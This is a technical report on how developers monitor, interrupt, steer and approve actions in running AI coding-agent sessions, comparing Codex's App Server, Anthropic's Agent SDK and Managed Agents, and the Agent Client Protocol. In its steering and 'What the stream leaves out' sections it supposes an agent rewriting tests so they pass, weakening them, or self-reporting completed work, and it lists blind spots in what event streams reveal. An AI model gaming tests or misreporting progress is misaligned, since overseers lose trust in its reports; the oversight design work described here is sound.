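# Control planes for live AI agent sessions: how people observe, stop and steer a running agent

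## What a control plane for an agent session is

An AI agent is a program that sends a task to a language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, sends back the results, and repeats this until the output specifies no more actions. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI work this way, reading files, running commands and editing code on a developer's behalf, sometimes for hours. The control plane of an agent session is the interface a person uses to watch the agent while it runs and to stop it, redirect it, approve a particular action, or change how much it may do without approval.

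Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a project's failing tests and then apply a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, for instance by adding a column or deleting a table. The developer can quickly restore a badly edited file, but if the migration deletes the wrong table in a live database, the data may be gone. So the developer will probably want to leave the agent alone while it fixes the tests and supervise it during the migration.

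### The agent loop

The program that runs the agent is the *harness*. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle that the Codex harness follows, and the other coding agents differ from it only in detail. The example would go roughly like this:

1. The developer types the request. The harness puts it together with general instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole to the model.
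2. The model's output contains a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names the shell (the tool for running commands) and the command that starts the tests.
3. The harness runs the command and adds its output, say three failures, to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation to the model. Further tool calls come back, to read the relevant files, edit one of them and run the tests again, and the harness carries out each in turn.
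5. Once the tests pass, the model's output asks for the command that applies the migration. The harness runs that too.
6. The model produces a closing message with no tool call in it. The loop ends, and the harness waits for the developer.

A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the accumulated history with every call to the model because, as Bolin explains, the calls are stateless, so the server running the model does not have to keep earlier ones. The harness therefore stores the session's history.

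The harness also partly controls when the loop ends. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes an "autopilot" mode for unattended work in which the model is supposed to mark the task as complete. If the model stops without doing so, the harness adds a message that the task is unfinished, and the loop starts again.

### Client, harness and model API

Two programs connect the developer to the model. The *client* is the one the developer sees, such as an editor, a terminal window, a web page or a phone app. The harness runs behind it and calls the *model API*, the network service that takes in a prompt and returns the model's output. The part of the harness that makes these calls is the *model API client*, which, despite its name, is unrelated to the client the developer sees.

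*Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that the web, terminal, editor and desktop versions of Codex all run on the same harness, and that OpenAI built an interface called the App Server to connect clients to it. GitHub describes a similar division for Copilot, in which the application sends the opening prompt, the command-line program runs tools and calls the model again, and the model's output determines whether there is another round. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a software package for developers, starts Claude Code as a separate process and exchanges messages with it.

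These programs can run on different machines. In the web version of Codex, the harness runs in a container on a server, and Chen notes that work continues there after the browser tab closes. In the service announced in OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), OpenAI hosts the harness, a customer's application sends it tasks, and the commands run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that OpenAI, the customer or another company can provide. Closing a window is therefore an unreliable way to stop an agent, because the window may only display work that is running elsewhere.

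A *session* is a lasting conversation between a person and an agent, together with its history and settings. Codex calls it a thread, and the Codex harness saves the history so that a client can disconnect, reconnect later and show the same timeline.

A *turn* is one stretch of work within a session, but vendors define its length differently. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the agent's closing answer as one turn, however many tool calls lie between. Anthropic, in its guide to the Agent SDK, counts each pass through the loop as a turn, and so does GitHub. The guide describes a session much like the first half of the example, with a test run, a look at two files, an edit followed by a second test run, and a closing answer. That session is one turn by Codex's definition and four by Anthropic's. The difference matters when setting a limit, because a cap of two turns in Anthropic's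 sense would end the session before the edit. The rest of this report uses "turn" in the longer, Codex sense.

A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of the task, such as finding all the code that depends on the table the migration will change. Claude's subagents return only their final answer to the agent that started them, so the main conversation doesn't include their intermediate steps.

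A *permission mode* is a session-wide setting that determines which tool calls the harness runs immediately, which it refuses, and which wait for approval. Claude Code has a default mode for interactive use, in which an application can show a person approval prompts. A second mode suits agents editing files on a developer's own machine. A third bypasses the prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments such as containers.

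### Control plane and data plane

The word "plane" comes from computer networking. *The Road to SDN*, by Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, defines the control plane as the part of a network that decides how to handle traffic and the data plane as the part that forwards traffic according to those decisions. Early telephone networks separated the two, but conventional internet routers combined them tightly, which made it hard to debug a configuration or predict how a network would route traffic. From around 2001 to 2007, researchers and engineers developed open interfaces between the two planes so that software outside a router could direct it.

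In an agent session, the data plane is the loop of prompts, model output, tool calls and results. The control plane is the set of messages that report on the loop or change how it runs.

Two ways of protecting the database illustrate the difference. The developer could write "ask me before you touch the database" in the opening request. That instruction travels through the data plane as text for the model, and it protects the database only as long as the model follows it. When the history of a long session approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the Claude harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may not survive. Alternatively, the developer could choose a permission mode that requires approval for every shell command. The harness then holds the migration command for approval, whatever the model outputs.

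A change of mode does affect the data plane. When a Codex user changes the approval mode mid-conversation, Bolin writes, the harness adds a message to the prompt describing the permissions now in force. The model can then plan around the new rules, but the harness handles the approval step itself.

The analogy with networks is loose in places. A network's control plane chooses the routes, but in an agent session the model chooses the next action and the control plane limits, redirects or ends what follows. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) puts control-plane updates in the range of milliseconds, which is faster than any person can approve commands. The paper assigns slower work, over minutes, hours or days, to a *management plane* that monitors, configures and maintains the devices. Vendors also use "agent control plane" for products that keep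 an inventory of a company's agents and set policy across all of them. Those products are closer to this management plane, while this report covers the single live session.

### Why a connection to the model is not enough

A developer building an agent from scratch starts with a model API client, which already provides a way to stop an individual model response. OpenAI tells developers to cancel an ordinary response by terminating the connection. A request in OpenAI's background mode keeps running after the connection drops, but developers can stop it with a separate cancel command.

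Suppose that ten seconds into the migration, the developer sees that it is running against the wrong database. Cancelling the model's response will not help, because the model is not generating one while the migration runs. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the API returns a response that ends with a request for a tool, the application runs the tool, and the application then sends the result in a new request. The migration command is an ordinary process on whatever machine the harness used, and it will continue until it finishes or something on that machine ends it. The harness is the natural place for a stop control because it started the process. A model API client on its own cannot reach that process.

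Approval has the same difficulty. For a tool that the harness runs, the API receives a description of the tool and returns a request to use it. The application then decides whether to ask the developer, check a list of permitted commands, or run the command immediately. The API doesn't enforce a permission mode on the developer's machine. At most, the model receives text describing the mode.

This holds for the shell commands in the example, but model companies run some tools themselves. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, and may do so several times within one request. OpenAI's model API can call remote tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. OpenAI makes these calls itself, so its *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* describes an approval step, in which the stream of output pauses by default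 until the developer approves the call. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documents a beta feature in which the model API also starts and coordinates subagents.

A workable rule is that the controls have to be in whichever program executes the action. The company name on an API doesn't reliably show which program that is. For example, OpenAI's comparison of its own products lists an API for calling models directly, a software kit that runs the loop inside the customer's application, and the hosted Codex harness. Only the first is a model API in the sense used here.

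### What a person may want to do during a session

Some limits work without anyone present. Before a session begins, a developer using Anthropic's SDK can cap the number of passes through the agent's loop or the money spent. These caps help stop an agent that runs too long, but the developer has to choose them without knowing what the agent will do. Live controls let the developer respond to what the agent does while it runs.

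In the example, the developer first wants to watch the agent. The harness reports each step in an *event stream*, an ordered series of messages. The client can use these messages to show that three tests failed and which file the agent is editing. Anthropic's *Session event stream*, which covers the company's hosted agents, separates the events a client receives to observe the session from those it sends to direct it.

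Suppose the developer then notices that the agent is rewriting the tests so that they pass, instead of fixing the faulty code. A new instruction, "leave the tests alone and fix the code," should reach the agent before it finishes the wrong job. Sending an instruction like this while the agent is working is called *steering*. OpenAI's *Agents API* distinguishes steering, which guides the agent during its current turn, from giving the session another task afterwards.

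Or the test run hangs, waiting for a server that never responds. The developer then needs an *interrupt*, a request to the harness to end work in progress. In this case, the interrupt has to end the command, but it should leave the session intact so that the agent can continue with the information it has already gathered.

When the tests pass, the migration comes next, and the developer may want stricter supervision than before because the next command can destroy data. The Agent SDK has calls that change the permission mode and other settings of a running session. Anthropic also suggests tightening permissions after the agent has read material from an untrusted source.

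Under the stricter mode, before running the migration, the harness sends the client an *approval request* that shows the command. In Codex, Chen writes, the turn pauses until the client answers. The developer can check the database name and allow or refuse the command. A refusal doesn't end the session. With Claude, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A developer who wants the migration dropped altogether has to tell the model so or interrupt.

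## How the interface is separated from the agent loop

When a developer stops a command or approves a migration, the interface has to pass that instruction to the harness. If the interface and the agent loop are in one program, a function call is enough, and nobody has to define a control plane. Codex started this way. OpenAI began to define messages between the interface and the agent loop only when a second client needed the same harness.

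### From a terminal program to the App Server

The first Codex interface was a terminal user interface (TUI), a text display inside a terminal window. It ran in the same process as the agent loop and, as Chen recounts, worked directly with the loop's internal data types. This made early development fast, because a programmer could change the loop and the display together, but it also meant that no other program could connect to the loop in the same way.

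Then OpenAI built an extension for the editor VS Code. The extension had to drive the same loop, show progress as it happened, and display diffs, line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after an edit. OpenAI first tried running Codex as an MCP server, which turned the whole coding agent into one tool that another program could call with a task. But a developer in the editor needs to follow and influence what happens between the call and the result. Chen reports that OpenAI had difficulty keeping to MCP's semantics in a way that made sense for VS Code. OpenAI still offers the MCP route for programs that only want to hand Codex a job, but warns that features such as diff updates may not carry over well.

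The replacement was OpenAI's own protocol, which mirrored the TUI's loop. It uses JSON-RPC, which lets one program call functions in another by sending short structured text messages. OpenAI did not at first expect anyone else to depend on the protocol. In October 2025, OpenAI's *codex-app-server* (2025) still described the message format as unstable and recommended it only for experimental interfaces. That version also had an experimental option in which the client sent the harness's requests to the model API, while the agent logic stayed in the harness.

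JetBrains then wanted to use the harness to put a full agent inside its programming editors, and Apple wanted to do the same in Xcode. OpenAI's desktop app also had to run many agents in parallel. A protocol that changed without notice would have broken these clients, so OpenAI turned the protocol into a backward-compatible interface, the App Server, which Chen described in February 2026.

### One request, many notifications

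"App Server" refers to both the protocol and the long-running process that hosts the sessions. Chen divides the process into four components. The stdio reader receives messages over standard input and output, the text channels an operating system gives every process. The message processor translates each message into an operation on the harness. The thread manager tracks the sessions and starts a core thread for each one. The core thread runs the agent loop.

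Suppose the developer has opened a session in VS Code and asks Codex to fix the tests and apply the migration. The traffic might include these messages, shortened here:

```
{"id": 7, "method": "turn/start", "params": {...}}
{"id": 7, "result": {"turn": {...}}}
{"method": "turn/started", "params": {...}}
{"id": 52, "method": "item/commandExecution/requestApproval", ...}
{"id": 52, "result": {"decision": "accept"}}
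```

The extension sends the opening line, a request that contains the developer's text. The stdio reader passes it to the message processor, which uses the thread manager to find the right core thread and submits the text to that thread. The server immediately sends a response with the same id, 7, so the extension can match it to the request even if other messages arrive in between. The response confirms that a turn exists, but no test has run yet.

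The server reports progress in notifications, which have no id because they need no answer. After `turn/started`, it reports each *item*, Codex's term for a single input, output or action. For the test run, it sends a notification when the command starts, more as output comes in, and another when the command ends. The file edit and the second test run follow the same pattern, and the server sends `turn/completed` when the turn ends. Since every item has at least a start and an end, a turn with 300 tool calls produces at least 600 notifications from a single request.

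The message processor translates the core thread's raw events into these notifications, a smaller, stable set that a client can display directly. OpenAI can therefore rewrite parts of the loop without breaking the editors that depend on it, though a client can show only what the translation includes.

The line with id 52 is a request from the server. If the migration needs approval, an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Codex App Server* gives this order of messages: a notification showing the pending command, the approval request, the client's decision, and a final notification with the outcome. The id ties the decision to this command. A client therefore has to answer requests as well as send them, and one that only displayed notifications would leave the turn paused at the migration.

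MCP also lets either side start a message, so two-way messaging alone doesn't explain why the MCP attempt failed. The App Server adds the concepts of threads, turns and items, which match what an editor has to show.

### The terminal interface becomes a client

In February 2026 Chen described a plan to make the TUI an ordinary client that would launch the App Server as a child process and exchange the same messages with it as an editor does. OpenAI carried out most of this plan within two months, although the first version kept everything in one process.

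OpenAI moved Codex's interfaces onto the App Server in stages. On March 8, it moved the command for non-interactive jobs onto an App Server that runs inside the calling program (OpenAI, *codex-app-server-client*, 2026). The server did not yet expose everything the TUI needed, so the TUI had to use both the old and new routes for a while (Traut, *Start TUI on embedded app server*). OpenAI's *Move TUI on top of app server (parallel code)* then copied the TUI into a parallel directory, adding more than 134,000 lines, and put the new version behind a switch. OpenAI's release notes list the new version as the default in Codex 0.117.0, which came out on March 26 according to Vaughan's *Codex App-Server TUI* (2026).

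Vaughan writes that the TUI now launches a child process, as Chen had planned, but OpenAI's code from that month suggests otherwise. It lets the TUI connect either to an App Server inside its own process or to a remote one. In the first case, the display and the agent loop still use the new protocol, including its opening handshake, but they exchange messages through memory. Because they share a process, the loop ends if the TUI's process dies.

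A separate process on the developer's own machine came later. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.148.0-alpha.22* (2026) describes an August test release with a command for browsing the sessions on a shared local daemon (a background process with no window of its own). Codex 0.149.0 followed on August 20 with a dashboard where the developer can open or stop any main session on the shared server (Vaughan, *Codex CLI v0.149.0*, 2026). By November, Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed an option to open the dashboard without the daemon, a way to switch between connected servers, and a fix to the in-process handshake. Because of that fix, the older in-process arrangement seems to remain in use alongside the daemon.

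The TUI is now an App Server client, as planned. Whether the agent keeps running after the terminal window closes still depends on which process runs the server.

Sharing a server also requires a different *transport*, the channel that carries the messages, because standard input and output connect a child process only to the program that launched it. By late April 2026, OpenAI's *codex-app-server* (2026) documented a Unix socket, a local connection point that other programs on the machine can open, intended for "control-plane clients". It also documented WebSocket, a two-way network connection, as experimental and unsupported.

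### Handshakes and versions

The client and the server may come from different releases or companies, so each connection begins with a handshake. In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the client sends an `initialize` request with its name and version, the server returns details of the system it runs on, and the client confirms with an `initialized` notification. The server rejects any other request that arrives before this handshake, and any second `initialize` on the same connection.

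The request can also declare *capabilities*, which are optional features for that connection. The server refuses experimental methods unless the client opts in to them. In the spring of 2026 the experimental methods included the one that stops all of a session's background terminals, so a client that kept to the stable interface couldn't use it. A client can also decline kinds of notification by name. The server ignores names it doesn't recognise, so a client that misspells a name gets no error and keeps receiving the unwanted notifications.

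Chen writes that the handshake lets the two sides agree on protocol versions, feature flags and defaults. OpenAI's published examples include the client's version number but no protocol version, and compatibility seems to depend on other measures. The VS Code extension and the desktop app ship with a copy of the server that OpenAI has tested with them. Xcode's client stays stable but can use a newer server, so it can get fixes between Xcode releases. Programmers can also generate a description of the message format from their installed version of Codex, which lets them find mismatches while building the client.

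OpenAI promises that older clients will work with newer servers, but not the reverse. An editor that adds a button for a recent control therefore has to check whether the server supports it, or handle the error when the developer presses the button.

### Control messages in the Claude Agent SDK

Anthropic's Agent SDK also starts the harness as a child process. In the App Server, nearly everything the client sends is a JSON-RPC request, including the developer's prompt, whereas the SDK sends the prompt as a conversation message and operations on the session as *control requests*, both over the same channel. Each control request has an id and a subtype that names the operation. The response repeats the id, so the SDK can pick it out of the stream of agent messages and return it to the part of the application that made the request.

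Bhat's *feat* (programmers' shorthand for a new feature) shows that a programmer can change the model with one function call in the Python version of the SDK. The programmer calls `set_model()`, and the SDK sends a control request with the subtype `set_model` and the model's name. The same update gave Python programmers a function for switching the permission mode, which the TypeScript version already had.

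These functions work only in what Anthropic calls streaming input mode, in which the application can keep sending messages after the session has begun. An application that submits a single prompt and waits for the answer cannot use them. In the migration, the developer can tighten permissions during the session only if the programmer who builds the client chooses streaming mode before the session starts.

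The SDK also has an `initialize` handshake, in which the application sends Claude Code its *hooks*, functions that run at set points in the agent's work. A hook might block any command that touches the live database. Since version 0.3.238 of the SDK, the reply can report whether Claude Code registered the hooks, so a developer can avoid relying on one that is missing. An application can repeat this handshake during a session, which the App Server does not allow.

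Anthropic keeps its SDK and Claude Code compatible mainly by packaging them together. Each SDK release includes a matching copy of Claude Code. SDK 0.3.191, for example, contains Claude Code 2.1.191. A feature that needs a certain Claude Code version therefore needs the SDK release with the same final number or a later one. An application can use a separately installed copy of Claude Code instead, but its programmer must then keep the two versions compatible.

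### Control by events in Claude Managed Agents

In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the harness on its own servers, so the client communicates with it over HTTP rather than through a child process. The client posts events and opens a separate stream to read what comes back. A prompt is a `user.message` event and an interrupt is a `user.interrupt` event. The call that sends an event returns as soon as Anthropic has queued it. Each event has a timestamp that stays empty until the session processes the event, so the client can tell whether a queued instruction has taken effect.

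Approvals also work differently from the App Server's. The App Server sends a request to a client and pauses the turn until the client responds. A hosted session may have no client connected when it reaches the migration command, so it records the tool call as an event, goes idle, and lists the ids of the events that need an answer. The client later posts a confirmation that includes the event's id. If the developer's laptop was closed at the time, the client can reconnect, read the latest idle event and find the migration command still waiting.

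In such a session, a customer can define *custom tools*, which the customer's own program runs instead of Anthropic's harness. The program then posts the result. If the developer's company had set up the migration as a custom tool, the command would run on the company's system, and the company's program would have to provide a way to stop it.

### What survives a closed laptop

Suppose the developer closes the laptop while the migration is running. When the harness runs as a local child process, it is on that laptop along with the files and the session's history. Codex writes the history to a log file, so it survives, but the agent cannot continue while the machine sleeps. If the database connection drops halfway through the migration, the outcome depends on how the database treats unfinished changes, and the agent's log may not show that outcome.

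Quitting the application does not reliably stop this kind of session either. Releasebot lists an October 31, 2026 update that let Codex app users choose whether to resume an interrupted local chat or keep it paused. From the November 10 version, the app automatically resumes eligible chats after a quit or crash if they were active in the past 24 hours and belong to the same account. A developer who quits the app to halt the migration could reopen it and find the agent working again.

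A local daemon keeps the agent running when the terminal window closes, but the agent still stops when the laptop sleeps. To avoid that, the developer can run the App Server on another machine and connect the TUI over the network, as OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* explains. The server then holds the session and unloads it only after 30 minutes with no clients and no activity. OpenAI's *Remote connections* describes how a developer can also use a phone to approve commands and steer the agent on a connected computer. The session uses that computer's files, credentials and permissions, so the phone is little help if that computer is asleep.

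For Codex web, one of OpenAI's worker programs creates a container, copies in the project, starts the App Server there and keeps a channel open to it. The browser sends the developer's instructions to OpenAI's backend over HTTP, and the backend passes them to the App Server. OpenAI can reuse the local protocol for this second step. The browser never connects to the App Server directly, and the session's state stays on the server.

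Managed Agents preserves more. Anthropic keeps the conversation history until the customer deletes the session, and it saves a checkpoint of the sandbox, including files and installed packages, whenever the session goes idle. A developer could return after the weekend and ask for another test run in the same environment.

| | Local child process | Container behind a web backend | Hosted service |
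|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Codex in VS Code, Claude Agent SDK | Codex web | Claude Managed Agents |
| Where the harness runs | On the developer's machine | In a container that OpenAI's worker creates | On Anthropic's servers |
| How controls reach it | Two-way messages over standard input and output | HTTP to the backend, then App Server messages into the container | Events over HTTP, with a separate stream for reading |
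| Where the session's state lives | In files on the developer's machine | On the server | On Anthropic's servers, with sandbox checkpoints |
| After the laptop closes | History survives, but the agent stops working | Work continues | Work continues until the agent finishes, needs an answer or reaches its budget |

The right-hand columns are clearly better for a long test run, but worse in one respect for a migration against the wrong database, because the developer has to get back online to stop it.

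### A protocol for one harness or for many

The Codex and Claude interfaces each serve a single company's harness, so an editor has to implement a separate interface for each agent it supports. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) is meant to avoid this by giving editors and agents a common set of messages. It began at Zed, which makes a code editor, and JetBrains supports it.

Chen objects that portable protocols often converge on the features all the agents share. If one agent can report a moved file and another can't, the common format may have no way to express the move, and the editor then shows less information than the harness has. The same could happen to an unusual stop control or a special kind of approval.

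ACP's history partly supports this objection. Many programmers built their clients around turns that began with a user's message and ended when the agent stopped. Agents then began doing more work in the background. Version 1 of the protocol did not forbid updates outside a turn, but Agent Client Protocol (2026) concedes that this often caused confusion and that enforcing the turn prevents useful behaviour. OpenAI can add a control to its harness and its protocol in the same release, whereas changes to a shared protocol have to wait until enough of its users agree.

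The ACP team published a draft of version 2 on July 20, 2026. In the draft, the response to a prompt now confirms that the agent has added the message to the conversation, and the agent reports separately when it is ready for new input. This separation leaves room for steering, queued messages and several clients on one session. The draft also lets agents report moved, copied and binary files, which addresses one gap between a common format and a specific harness.

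The draft relies on extensions for features that are not yet common. An agent can use its own values in many parts of a message if their names begin with an underscore, and an older client should tolerate them. Some extensions have later become part of the protocol. The team develops the protocol through written proposals, called RFDs, that others can comment on, and more than 15 shipped during version 1.

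Extensions address only part of Chen's objection. An editor that receives an unfamiliar value can keep running, but it can't offer the developer a button for a feature it doesn't recognise. Adding support for one agent's extension means writing code for one harness again. The draft's permission requests address the objection better. Each request must have its own title, and its subject can be something other than a tool call. An editor could therefore show a readable question about the migration even if it didn't recognise that kind of subject.

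The ACP team expected parts of the version 2 draft to change and asked developers not to ship it by default in production yet. Programs that adopt it should negotiate the version when they connect and keep supporting version 1, since many other programs will continue to use only version 1. For a time, programmers will have to test both.

Companies can use both approaches. Codex can work inside ACP editors through an adapter that translates between the two sets of messages. JetBrains supports ACP and is also one of the partners for which OpenAI built the App Server. A portable client is probably enough for the migration if it passes on the approval request and can interrupt the running command. A team that depends on a control found in only one harness, such as Codex's method for ending background terminals, has good reason to use that harness's own protocol.

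## How a person sees what a session is doing

The developer has to know what the agent is doing to decide whether to stop a command or approve a migration. Most of what a client shows comes from the event stream, and a client that connects late gets the rest from stored history.

### One test run in the event stream

In Codex, the notifications for the first test run might look like this, shortened here:

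```
{"method": "item/started", "params": {"item": {"type": "commandExecution", "id": "cmd_1", ...}}}
{"method": "item/commandExecution/outputDelta", "params": {"itemId": "cmd_1", ...}}
{"method": "item/completed", "params": {"item": {"id": "cmd_1", "exitCode": 1, ...}}}
```

The opening notification contains the command and the folder it runs in, so the client can show that the tests have started. Each `outputDelta` contains more output, which the client adds to what it already has. The closing notification contains the item in its final form, which can include the collected output, the exit code and the time taken.

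OpenAI tells programmers to treat this final item as authoritative, so a client should use it to replace whatever it has assembled from the pieces. The pieces are useful for showing progress, but a client that connected halfway through the test run will have missed some of them. OpenAI also warns that the pieces of a proposed plan, when joined, may not exactly match the final text.

"Completed" means only that the item has ended. Test programs normally return a non-zero exit code when tests fail, but the item still completes, as does an item for a command that the developer refuses to allow. A client that put a green tick beside every completed item would be misleading.

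The server also sends updates about the turn as a whole, including the latest combined diff and the agent's plan, with each step marked pending, in progress or completed. The agent supplies the plan, so a "fix the tests" step marked completed is the agent's own account of its work. The exit code is better evidence because it comes from the test program.

Claude Managed Agents sends the agent's text only after the model finishes the response containing it, unless the client turns on previews. A developer who sees nothing new for a minute may just be waiting for a long response.

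### How ACP updates what is on the screen

In version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), the harness can revise a message or tool call at any time by sending only the parts that have changed. The ACP team moved this version from draft to preview on November 20, 2026. Programmers can now build on it, but the team cautions that it may still change and suggests that clients let users opt in.

Each update names the thing to change by its type and id. A field that the update omits stays as it was, `null` clears a field, and any other value replaces what was there. A *chunk*, a separate kind of update for streamed output, adds to the existing content. For the test run, four messages might have these effects:

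| Message | What it contains | What the developer then sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Update | `title`: "Run tests"; `status`: in progress; `content`: "Running 48 tests" | **Run tests** (in progress)<br>Running 48 tests |
| 2. Chunk | "test_login failed" | **Run tests** (in progress)<br>Running 48 tests<br>test_login failed |
| 3. Update | `status`: completed; `content`: "45 passed, 3 failed" | **Run tests** (completed)<br>45 passed, 3 failed |
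| 4. Update | `content`: `null` | **Run tests** (completed) |

The content of message 3 replaces both earlier lines, but the title stays because the message omits it. Message 4 withdraws the output, perhaps because a test printed a database password. The client has to apply the messages in the order it receives them. If the chunk arrived after message 3, "test_login failed" would appear below the final count.

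In *Message Updates*, ACP's lead maintainer Ben Brandt explains that version 1 mostly sent the conversation in chunks, and an agent could not take back text it had already sent. Chunks were also awkward when the agent already had the whole message, such as when it replayed an old session.

Under the new rules, the first update fixes an item's place in the timeline, and later updates change the item there, even after the agent has finished. A developer who has scrolled past the test results may not notice that they have changed unless the client marks the revision.

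### Working, waiting or idle

Clients also need a short answer to whether the agent is busy. Codex gives each session a status, and sends a notification when the status of a loaded session changes. ACP and Managed Agents have their own versions, and they differ most when the migration is waiting for approval:

| Moment in the session | Codex | ACP version 2 | Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are running | `active` | `running` | `running` |
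| The migration needs approval | `active`, with the flag `waitingOnApproval` | `requires_action` | `idle`, with the stop reason `requires_action` |
| The agent has finished | `idle` | `idle`, usually with the stop reason `end_turn` | `idle`, with the stop reason `end_turn` |

In Managed Agents, "idle" means the agent has stopped and is waiting, perhaps for a new task, an approval or a larger budget. A client that displayed "idle" as "done" would hide the pending migration.

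Codex also has the statuses `notLoaded`, for a session that is stored but not in memory, and `systemError`. ACP has `unknown`, for cases such as when a harness loses contact with a subagent on another machine. The client must then stop showing the earlier `running` status as confirmed.

Each ACP state is a snapshot of all the session's foreground work. In version 1, a client learned that a turn was over when it received the response to its prompt. A second client that joined midway had sent no prompt, so it had no response to wait for. benbrandt's *v2 Prompt Lifecycle* lists this as one of the problems that led to the redesign. A snapshot is equally useful to both clients, and receiving the same one twice is harmless because a second `idle` doesn't count as a second completion.

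A single state for the whole session can hide a pending approval request. Suppose a subagent is still searching the code for uses of the table while the migration waits for approval. Under Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt Lifecycle*, the state stays `running` as long as some foreground work can progress, and clients are expected to show approval requests separately. In Managed Agents, a tool call can likewise wait for confirmation while other workflows keep the session running. A client that alerts the developer only when the state changes would not alert them in either case.

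The state can also make a session look less active than it is. Suppose the agent starts the migration as a background command, writes "The migration is under way" and ends its response. No foreground work remains, so the session becomes `idle` while the migration is still changing the database.

ACP's state updates can now include a list of background work, which can contain running processes, unfinished tool calls such as a scheduled task, and subagents. An empty list means that nothing is running in the background, but the client must not treat a missing list as empty, because it means only that the harness has not reported any background work. A process stays on the list until it exits, even if it prints nothing, since a lack of output doesn't show that it has hung or finished. Agents should leave out their own housekeeping, such as tidying up stored memories.

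Agents don't have to support the list. When one does, a client can show "idle, migration still running" and warn the developer that closing the session would also stop the background work.

### Coming back to a session

A developer who closes the laptop during the test run later needs to see what happened while they were away and what is happening now.

In Codex, a client can read a stored session without joining it. The `thread/read` method returns the session's status and, on request, its full history. It doesn't load the session into memory or subscribe the client to new events, so it suits a developer who only wants to check whether the tests passed. For a long history, the client can fetch the turns page by page, newest first. To follow new events or continue the conversation, the client uses `thread/resume`.

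Managed Agents keeps the history separate from the live stream, and a new stream contains only events emitted after it opens. A client that fetched the history before opening the stream would miss any events in between, possibly including the request to approve the migration. Anthropic therefore recommends opening the stream first. The two then overlap, and the client removes the duplicates by id. For example, if the history ends at event 60 and the stream has already delivered events 59, 60 and 61, the client shows the history, skips the streamed copies of 59 and 60, and continues from 61.

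ACP version 2 has a single method for rejoining a session, and the client chooses whether it also wants the history. Agent Client Protocol specifies the order:

1. The harness replays the stored conversation, if the client asked for it.
2. It sends the current details of any listed background work that the replay did not cover.
3. It sends a snapshot of the current state.
4. It answers the request to rejoin.

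The snapshot is required even without a replay, so a client never has to infer from old messages whether the agent is still working. If the broken connection made a pending approval request unusable, the harness should resend it or end the wait safely.

A client that reconnects cannot reliably remove duplicates by id. A user message that the harness keeps must have the same id in the replay, but other ids, such as those of tool calls, may change. If the client merged the replay with its old copy, it could show the same test run twice. Under ACP, clients should therefore discard their old copy and rebuild the session from the full replay.

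A replay also omits some of what the developer would have seen live, including temporary notices, past cost figures and any messages the harness did not keep. benbrandt's *Session Resume Replay* explains that the harness may send only the latest version of each item, not every update that led to it. In the four-message example, a developer who reconnected afterwards might see a finished test run with no output and no sign that there had been any. Someone investigating a bad migration would need a fuller log.

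A harness also needs a rule for sessions that nobody is watching. Codex's server unloads a session after 30 minutes without clients or activity and changes its status to `notLoaded`, but a client can still resume it from the log. In ACP, the harness may either continue or cancel foreground work when the connection ends. If an editor works with many ACP agents, a test run may therefore continue or stop when the editor closes, depending on the agent.

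Rejoining a session can have side effects, such as reconnecting the agent to its tools. A draft proposal for the Agent Client Protocol would add a status request without side effects. The request would return only whether the session is in memory, stored or unknown to the agent.

### What the stream leaves out

A developer who reads every event still won't see everything the agent does. For example, they may not see all of the model's reasoning. Codex can stream readable summaries of it, but it can stream the raw text only for models that support this. If the agent considered weakening the tests and the summary omitted that, the developer would have to find out from the edit.

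Scripts leave a more serious gap in what the developer can see of the migration. When the agent edits a file with Codex's patch tool, the client receives the file's path and a diff, but when the agent runs `./migrate.sh`, the client receives the command, its output and its exit code. If the script deletes a table without printing anything, the stream contains no event for the deletion. A client can ask the App Server to watch particular files, but this won't reveal changes in a remote database. The developer has to read the script to know what the migration will do, and query the database to know what it did.

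A person can't rely on a tool's label to know what the tool does. *Session Channel*, part of Microsoft's documentation for a protocol that connects clients such as VS Code to agents, describes hints that mark a tool as read-only or potentially destructive. Microsoft calls these hints advisory and doesn't guarantee that they match the tool's behavior. A client can use them to choose an icon, but a "read-only" label is weak grounds for letting a command run on a live database.

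Subagents create a different problem, because their events may be missing or may arrive mixed together. AG-UI, a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, labels each piece of output with the subagent that produced it. Its documentation, *Subagents*, gives the example of three researchers working in parallel, whose messages the client would show as one block of text without those labels.

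ACP can give each subagent its own session, whose state also appears in the parent session. It also distinguishes the parent agent's messages from the user's, so a developer could see that a subagent's instruction to "skip the failing test" came from another agent. In Managed Agents, Anthropic copies a subagent's approval requests to the main conversation, so the developer can answer them without following every subagent.

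Some gaps in what a person sees arise because the client has declined certain notifications. A Codex client that declines the partial text of the agent's messages loses little, because the full text arrives at the end. If it declined `item/completed`, it would lose the authoritative version. It still receives approval requests, because a client can decline notifications but not requests.

### Watching many sessions at once

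A developer running ten agents can't follow ten event streams, so clients show a list with a line or two for each session. Codex's dashboard is one example.

Microsoft's protocol specifies what such a line can contain. Each session has a title, a status, a short description of its current activity and the time of its last change. The summary can also include the number of files changed and of lines added and deleted. A client can show all this without subscribing to the sessions themselves.

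One session may contain several chats. Under Microsoft's rules, the session's status normally comes from the main chat, but if any chat needs input or has hit an error, the whole session should show that. If the migration is waiting for approval in a side chat, the developer sees "input needed" in the list even though the main chat is quiet.

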